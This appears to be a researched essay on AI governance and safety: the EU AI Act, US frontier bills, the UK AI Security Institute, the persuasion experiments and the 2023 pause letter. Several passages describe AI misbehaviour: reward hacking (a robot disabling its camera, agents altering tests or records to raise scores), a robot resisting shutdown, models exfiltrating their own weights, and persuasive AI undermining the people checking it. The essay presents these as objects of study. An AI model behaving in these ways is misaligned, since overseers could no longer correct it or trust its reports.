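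Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the first U.S. Senate hearing on AI oversight with remarks on the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), which are closer to AI ethics than to AI safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then proposed a new licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits, according to the law firm Crowell's *Overview of the First U.S. Senate Hearing on the Oversight of A.I*. These remedies are closer to AI safety. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review board like the U.S. Food and Drug Administration and more money for AI safety research. Both men would have preferred an international regulator, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*.

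Montgomery argued for what IBM calls "precision regulation". She pointed out that people can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and the rules depend mainly on which they are making. She said Congress should likewise regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The riskiest uses would have the strictest rules, and companies would have to assess the impact of those uses and test for bias. She said regulating generative AI separately from its applications would be "a serious error".

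IBM's proposal was close to the EU's 2021 risk tiers. Montgomery also wanted companies to have AI ethics boards, or something similar, and told the senators that IBM's own board had been "central" to the company's withdrawal from general-purpose facial recognition. Her testimony is the most direct evidence of the board's role in that decision, although she was one of its co-chairs.

Montgomery did not discuss licensing in her written testimony, but IBM later said it opposed "an AI licensing regime". In an article carried by IT-Online, the company compared AI with semiconductors. It argued that governments have never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulate when, where and how people use them.

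The comparison is imperfect because a chip does nothing until somebody chooses what to run on it, whereas a model can have a dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws, that its developer never intended and may not know about. A rule about a model's use may also be hard to enforce once the developer has published the model for anyone to download. But a licensing agency has to decide which models are too dangerous to release, and in 2023 nobody had reliable tests for that.

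Both proposals suited the companies that made them. IBM sells AI to other businesses and publishes some of its models openly, so it had good reason to oppose licensing. OpenAI was the leading developer at the time, and a licensing agency could have made it harder for smaller competitors to catch up. But *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials against treating its general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

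IBM's position has since softened a little. In 2026 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, still preferred to regulate uses of AI. He told Fox Business that banking regulators had never treated AI as a separate technology, but looked at its use in payments or customer service (*IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*). But PYMNTS reports that he accepted government reviews of models for national security risks, as long as they took only "a few days or a few weeks". In June he backed a narrowed executive order from President Trump, according to Axios' *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026). A short security review is much less demanding than a general licence, but it still checks the model itself, whatever its use.

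### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Both AI safety and AI ethics groups wanted the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for this since 2021. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a statement with the same demand. Its signatories included Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the Gender Shades study.

Their reasons differed. The Future of Life Institute was concerned with what increasingly capable models might do. The AI Now statement was more about harm that originates in a model's development, for example from biased data, and that a customer can't remove afterwards. Its signatories did not want developers to escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer.

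In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Two developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict duties. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a compromise in December.

The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

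The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this figure is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10^24, below the threshold, while 400 billion parameters and the same data give 3.6 × 10^25, above it.

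The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. But a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, which it can't do for most abilities. A provider may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

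These duties depend on the model's capabilities, so IBM's rule about uses does not explain them. A developer has to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk but does not need permission to release it. The EU did not adopt the licensing agency Altman proposed.

The Act's introductory recitals show how much had changed since the 2019 footnote. They mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" as possible systemic risks. They also include harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, so the text covers concerns of both the ethics and safety communities.

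The Commission then appointed independent experts to turn the duties into a code of practice, and nearly 1,000 participants commented. People from AI safety and the governance work that grew out of it had prominent roles. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had become one of the best-known voices on catastrophic risk, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risks. The vice-chairs of the group on developers' internal governance included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Anka Reuel, who had written about ethics boards with Schuett and Carlier.

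The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every developer of such a model would have to assess. The final code, published in July 2025, requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is no longer on the compulsory list. Civil society groups objected to the change while the experts were still drafting.

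One defence of the shorter list is that the high-risk rules deal with discrimination where it occurs, as in hiring or credit. That defence is weaker now than it was in 2025, because the EU has since postponed those rules.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept, evaluates the model, usually arranges outside testing, and reports to the Commission around the time of release. The developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Breaches include cases where a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's systems.

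The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and IBM signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### How standards supply the detail

For high-risk systems, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. The Commission has therefore asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write more detailed technical standards. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, making it a harmonised standard. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. Providers can choose not to follow the standard, but they then have to prove compliance in some other way.

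This gives the people who draft standards a lot of influence. If a standard requires the résumé screener's maker to compare the selection rates of men and women, the maker's documents will show the gap. If it instead requires the maker to count disagreements with the recruiters, the system will look perfect. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, where groups representing the public have little influence.

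ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fill the gap, because it starts from a company's own objectives and the Act from other people's health, safety and rights.

The European standards are late. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, while the rest were still in development.

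The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It recommends the code of practice as a practical way to comply, but following the code does not give a developer the same legal presumption of compliance as following a harmonised standard.

### What applies in December 2026

The missing standards were one of the EU's main reasons for delaying part of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also cites slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the regulation's approval on 16 June, and it took effect on 27 July. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

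| Duty | Applies from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force; added by the Omnibus |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force; the Commission could enforce them from August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
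| Disclosure duties for chatbots and synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | In force; older generative systems had until 2 December to start marking their output |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Delayed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Delayed from August 2027 |

The Omnibus also weakened companies' duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

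A company that sells the hiring agent in December 2026 already has to make sure applicants know they are chatting with a machine, unless this is obvious. An employer can't use the agent to read applicants' emotions from their faces or voices. The developer of the underlying language model has its own duties. But the requirements to examine training data for bias, keep logs and allow human oversight will not apply for another year. Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

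The high-risk requirements will apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company could therefore benefit from launching early and leaving a poor design alone, although this would be difficult with an agent whose underlying model changes every few months.

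So far the delay has affected AI ethics more than AI safety. The EU has postponed the high-risk tier, which contains much of what rights groups gained from the Act. The duties safety researchers cared about most, those for models with systemic risk, are in force. The reason is probably preparation more than favouritism, since developers of general-purpose models had a finished code to follow, while makers of high-risk systems had no finished standards.

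Some of the amendments address AI ethics concerns. More companies may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The ban on sexual images applies to systems intended to produce them, and to systems without reasonable safeguards that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them. The suggested safeguards include training a model to refuse requests for such images and filtering its output. Safety teams at AI companies also use these methods, so the EU is relying on technical safety work to prevent a harm that rights campaigners have long fought.

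In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the delay leaves most of them in place. Someone who supports the requirements could dislike the delay just as much, because people will go without the protection until at least December 2027.

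### The American bills

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In early December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for federal rules.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

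| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside AI companies |
| Rules on release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

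The MONITOR Act would establish the kind of licensing that Altman recommended in 2023 and IBM opposes. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in other ways, making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of AI research. The EU's AI Act contains no such limits.

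None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a change from the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

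The American bills are much narrower than the AI Act. They apply to the most advanced models and their developers, so none of them would cover an employer who uses the résumé screener. They also give the government more control before a release. In Europe, the developer of a model with systemic risk evaluates it and reports to the Commission but doesn't have to wait for approval, though the Commission can demand the model's withdrawal later.

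The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and was the only bipartisan proposal of the three in early December. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Hashim considers the wait the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The draft also depends on government safety standards, and if those take as long as Europe's have, companies could wait well beyond 18 months to learn what they have to do.

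## The UK AI Security Institute and technical AI safety

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the American bills would let the government block dangerous ones. These rules depend on people knowing how to test a model and how to respond to the results. Researchers in technical AI safety mostly work on the system itself, whereas ethics boards can refuse projects and regulators can fine companies.

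The AI Security Institute, a British government body, does some of this research. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and planned to test AI systems for bias and discrimination, as well as for loss of control and the ability to help with weapons. In February 2025 the government renamed it and said the institute would not focus on bias.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Much of the vocabulary of technical safety appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought arguments about superintelligent machines could become needlessly speculative, so they concentrated on accidents with the machine learning of the time. They defined an accident as harm that a system causes when its designer intended something else. They supported work on fairness and privacy but treated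 it as a separate subject. One of the six, Paul Christiano, also sat on the IEEE committee on general intelligence.

They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
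- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and nobody has time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration.** It tries out new ways of mopping, and one of them involves putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean in an office, and the same habits are dangerous on a factory floor.

The hiring agent that changed leaving dates to improve its score would be hacking its reward.

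Simple ways of preventing side effects tend to create new problems. A designer could penalise the robot in proportion to how much the room has changed since the start, but the robot would then try to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. That requires a definition of doing nothing, and a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Another idea is to penalise the robot for having precise control over its surroundings, measured in bits. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not, so the penalty would be small.

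Nobody had fully solved any of the five problems by late 2026. Reward hacking and scalable oversight are more pressing now than in 2016, because developers train agents on long tasks whose results are hard to check. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can sometimes pass by altering them. Side effects matter more when an agent can send emails and edit databases. Distributional shift affects any model given unfamiliar inputs. Safe exploration has probably changed the most, since language models do much of their trial-and-error learning in closed software environments, where a failed experiment does little damage. It is still a serious problem for robots and for agents that learn while in use.

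In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched each of three problems from the 2016 scheme to a real case and looked for aspects that existing frameworks handled badly. The scheme sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so it has no obvious place for a case in which an employer buys a sound hiring system and uses it for the wrong purpose.

### Safety engineering

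Engineers were making aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants safer long before people worried about superintelligence. In the University of York blog post *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Francis Rhys Ward distinguishes this engineering tradition from the newer "AI safety/longtermist community". Ward knew both communities because he had worked at York's programme on assuring autonomous systems and was about to start a doctorate in safe and trusted AI.

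Safety engineers set requirements for a particular system, then gather evidence that it meets them. The newer community is more interested in what very capable systems would do to achieve a goal. Ward uses Stuart Russell's example of a robot that resists shutdown because it still has coffee to fetch. A safety engineer would be more likely to ask how hot the coffee is and what happens if the robot trips.

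One of the older tradition's main tools is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the hiring agent, one claim might be that it can't alter personnel records. The argument would be that it has read-only access, and the evidence would be the access settings and the results of attempts to bypass them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews how people build such arguments for AI and aims to provide reusable templates. It leaves out work on ethics or governance that has no clear link to safety cases.

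Older safety methods do not transfer completely to trained models. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that software safety engineering relies on people having explicitly programmed the system's control structure. Nobody wrote a line of code that makes a trained model reject a particular applicant, so an engineer cannot look it up as they could the line that opens a valve. In a safety case, the read-only setting is easy to defend, but it is much harder to support a claim that the agent would never try to change the records.

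### What peer-reviewed safety papers are about

Before comparing ethics papers with safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the safety literature alone in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After screening and reading, they kept 383.

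They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example a classifier that performs badly because some of its training labels are wrong. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its decisions, and the third with systems whose designers had misunderstood or misstated what was needed. The smallest group covered "undesirable behavior", such as agents that modify themselves, bypass their own reward signals or resist correction. Only some of the papers in that group discussed existential risk directly.

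Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary technological safety. They think defining it by existential risk shuts out researchers who have other motives, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general. They do not want anyone to stop studying existential risk.

The review is good evidence that most peer-reviewed work on safety concerns ordinary failures, but weaker evidence about the people who call themselves the AI safety community, because it mostly left out preprints and forum posts. The search term "robust" is common in statistics and probably brought in researchers from outside that community, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive. They also counted misaligned goals under "lack of control enforcement", the fourth-largest group, so the newer community's concerns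 are not confined to the smallest group.

### What the institute set out to test

The search for that review ended on 1 November 2023, the day an AI safety summit opened in Britain. The government launched its new institute at the summit, having developed it from a taskforce set up earlier that year.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The minister's foreword quotes I. J. Good on taking science fiction seriously. But the plan that follows is broader than the narrow sense of AI safety, with four priorities for testing:

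- abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons
- effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, loss of privacy, psychological harm, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself

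The institute was not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one.

Testing a model before release gives its developer time to fix problems, but it depends on companies granting access. By early 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun some pre-release testing, but as of that April many companies had not let it test their most advanced models before release. Effects on society are harder to test early. The institute's founding plan was to study them partly through usage data and incident reports, because discrimination may only become visible once many people are using a system.

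To assess misuse, the institute measures "human uplift", or how much a model helps someone carry out a harmful task compared with existing tools such as internet search. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 25 of 100 with a search engine, the uplift is 5 percentage points. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* also describes tests of agents that plan ahead and use tools such as web browsers.

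The UK AI Security Institute still tests models after release. In 2026 it reported that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

### What changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

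In the same press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a statement titled *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

That is only partly true. Misuse was a priority from the beginning, and freedom of speech was not among the four testing priorities, so the government was ruling out work it had never promised. But the priorities did include bias and discrimination, and the institute had worked on them. We Count's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations* describes two early case studies on misuse and bias. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had promised research on "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme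 ones.

The press release did not explain what would happen to the institute's work on privacy, psychological harm or democracy. It also left out loss of control, the risk that many people in AI safety care about most. Kyle's statement to Parliament did include that risk, warning that danger might come "from the models themselves".

### For and against the narrower remit

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) argued that AI models had clearly improved over 18 months in abilities relevant to national security. He also thought the public expected an AI security institute to deal with serious risks. His department would handle bias outside the institute, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination.

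The founding document contains another argument for narrowing the remit, although the government did not use it that way at the time. Only a government can properly test whether a model helps with certain weapons, because the testers need secret knowledge. Outsiders can do at least some tests for bias, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with facial recognition. A small public body might reasonably concentrate on what nobody else can do. This would also spare it from choosing between measures of fairness, which is politically awkward for a government, as the dispute over COMPAS suggests.

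Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's focus. He told The Independent (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that it was unclear whether anyone else would now deal with these harms. The agency's founding document had said that its tests of social effects would build on the work of the Ada Lovelace Institute, among others. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact worried that decisions about training data would be left to the largest internet platforms.

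Birtwistle has a good point about who else would do the work. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people trying to reduce bias, but that is different from testing the most advanced models before release. The institute had technical staff and growing access to those models, which most outside researchers lack. It could have kept a small programme on discrimination without giving up its work on weapons.

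AI Now raised a different objection, about independence. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the use of advanced models in defence. But she feared that superficial checks would lead to such systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the institute's new name. Another government unit was responsible for that agreement, which covered economic opportunities and public services, but the institute depends on the goodwill of companies like Anthropic for early access to their models.

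Others wanted less attention to risk. Bhatti argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good ways of using AI.

### The American institute

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CIO Dive quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. The new centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for foreign influence in systems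 made by America's adversaries.

Both governments thus kept weapons and cyberattacks among their concerns, but the American centre took on a more commercial role. In March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's areas of focus as encouraging AI use across the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American systems and deploying them securely.

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw the renaming as a sign of a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation and speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission had survived the change. Testing did continue, and in 2026 the centre announced agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center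 for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). But an organisation that also has to promote American AI may find it harder to publish results that would discourage people from buying it.

In October 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes President Trump's attempt to replace "AI" with "SI". Safety researchers had reserved "superintelligence" for possible future systems, but NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, applies "SI" to systems that companies already sell.

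### AI against professional persuaders

The British institute dropped bias as a topic but continued to study persuasion. Its founding document had mentioned persuasion twice, as an ability that criminals or propagandists could misuse and as an effect on society.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. The researchers came from the institute, Oxford and other universities, and included Christopher Summerfield, who had joined the institute to lead its work on social effects.

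In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. A later experiment used professional canvassers.

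| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

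The researchers had more success when they slowed down the AI. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When it had to write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

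This suggests that volume matters more than charm. It also bears on the fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring messages to their personalities. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on this. One study found that tailoring made messages significantly more persuasive, but earlier work by Hackenburg and others found only small effects.

In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21 pence, more than three times as much.

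When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Participants were also paid, and few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so the results don't show how often it would try to do so on its own.

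The accuracy results are the most troubling for AI ethics. Whether participants thought the AI had lied to them was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. The AI Act's rule that chatbots must identify themselves is also unlikely to protect people much from persuasion because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in earlier research.

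For AI safety, the same results make scalable oversight look harder. Developers often train models on people's judgements of their answers, and a system with the wrong goal could persuade the people who are supposed to check it. A recruiter who approves the hiring agent's decisions would face this problem if the agent gave thirty reasons for every rejection. Capping the length of its explanations might help the recruiter check them, although even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

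## The 2023 pause letter and the dispute between ethics and safety

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. From then on, researchers in AI ethics warned that talk of catastrophe distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. People in AI safety replied that the two concerns could coexist, and that their critics were ignoring the worst possible outcomes. When the British institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, critics similarly feared that nobody else would take the subject on.

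### What the letter asked for and who signed it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. If companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

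The letter gives its reasons as four questions: whether to let machines flood people with propaganda, whether to automate all the jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The first two questions would also fit in at FAccT.

The letter is dated 22 March but appeared on 28 March. Within three days more than 2,000 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute also publicised the support of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the writer Yuval Noah Harari. PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that some signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute then began verifying new signatures, and it now lists 31,810.

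Many signatories did not want exactly what the letter asked for. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and got 37 replies, 21 of them in interviews (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee an apocalypse. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Alan Winfield, who led the work on IEEE's transparency standard, wanted to get regulators' attention. Others mentioned misinformation, job losses, environmental damage and the concentration of power in a few companies. The respondents may not be typical, but a signature was clearly poor evidence that someone belonged to AI safety in the narrow sense.

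No general pause followed.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter's first reference is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on the risks of large language models. Three days after the letter came out, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected most of it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had already proposed. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They said the letter did not address three current harms: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They traced the omission to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology.

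Gebru and colleagues also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language leads people to trust a chatbot's output too readily and shifts responsibility from the companies that build a system to the system itself. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, including gig workers, artists, and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering harmful output.

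Their claim that the letter addressed none of these harms goes too far. The letter does mention propaganda and says that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about such risks. But it has nothing on the workers who label data or on the artists whose work companies use without permission. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" and complained that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT4". She thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation, a major donor, gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021.

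The institute has since paid more attention to present harms. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice on both current and future harms, and its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns about unaccountable institutions concentrating power. The institute has also taken a stronger position on extreme risks. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

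### The distraction argument

The complaint soon spread beyond the four authors. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, discusses this line at length. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee said exaggerated fears about existential risk must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But it also thought nobody could rule out a catastrophe, and it recommended compulsory safety tests for high-risk models, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*.

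The full argument has four premises:

1. Attention, money and political will are limited.
2. Talk of existential risk uses some of them up.
3. Present harms get less as a result.
4. The remedies differ enough for this to matter.

The most detailed reply is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which finds the argument largely unsupported. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral. Another co-author, Carina Prunkl, had earlier criticised the division of AI issues into near-term and long-term.

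Foundation budgets and parliamentary hours are limited at any one time, but the share that goes to AI can grow. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) measured speeches in 33 parliaments and found that AI's share rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. The part of that debate connected with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these figures shows that speech about AI and work tripled as a share of all parliamentary speech, from about 0.19% to 0.57%, in the years when warnings of extinction were most prominent. Some of those speeches were about skills and productivity rather than harm.

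Existential risk gets little news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news media in 27 countries, found that existential risks came fifth of six categories in coverage, well behind risks to society and legal rights and ahead of only environmental risks.

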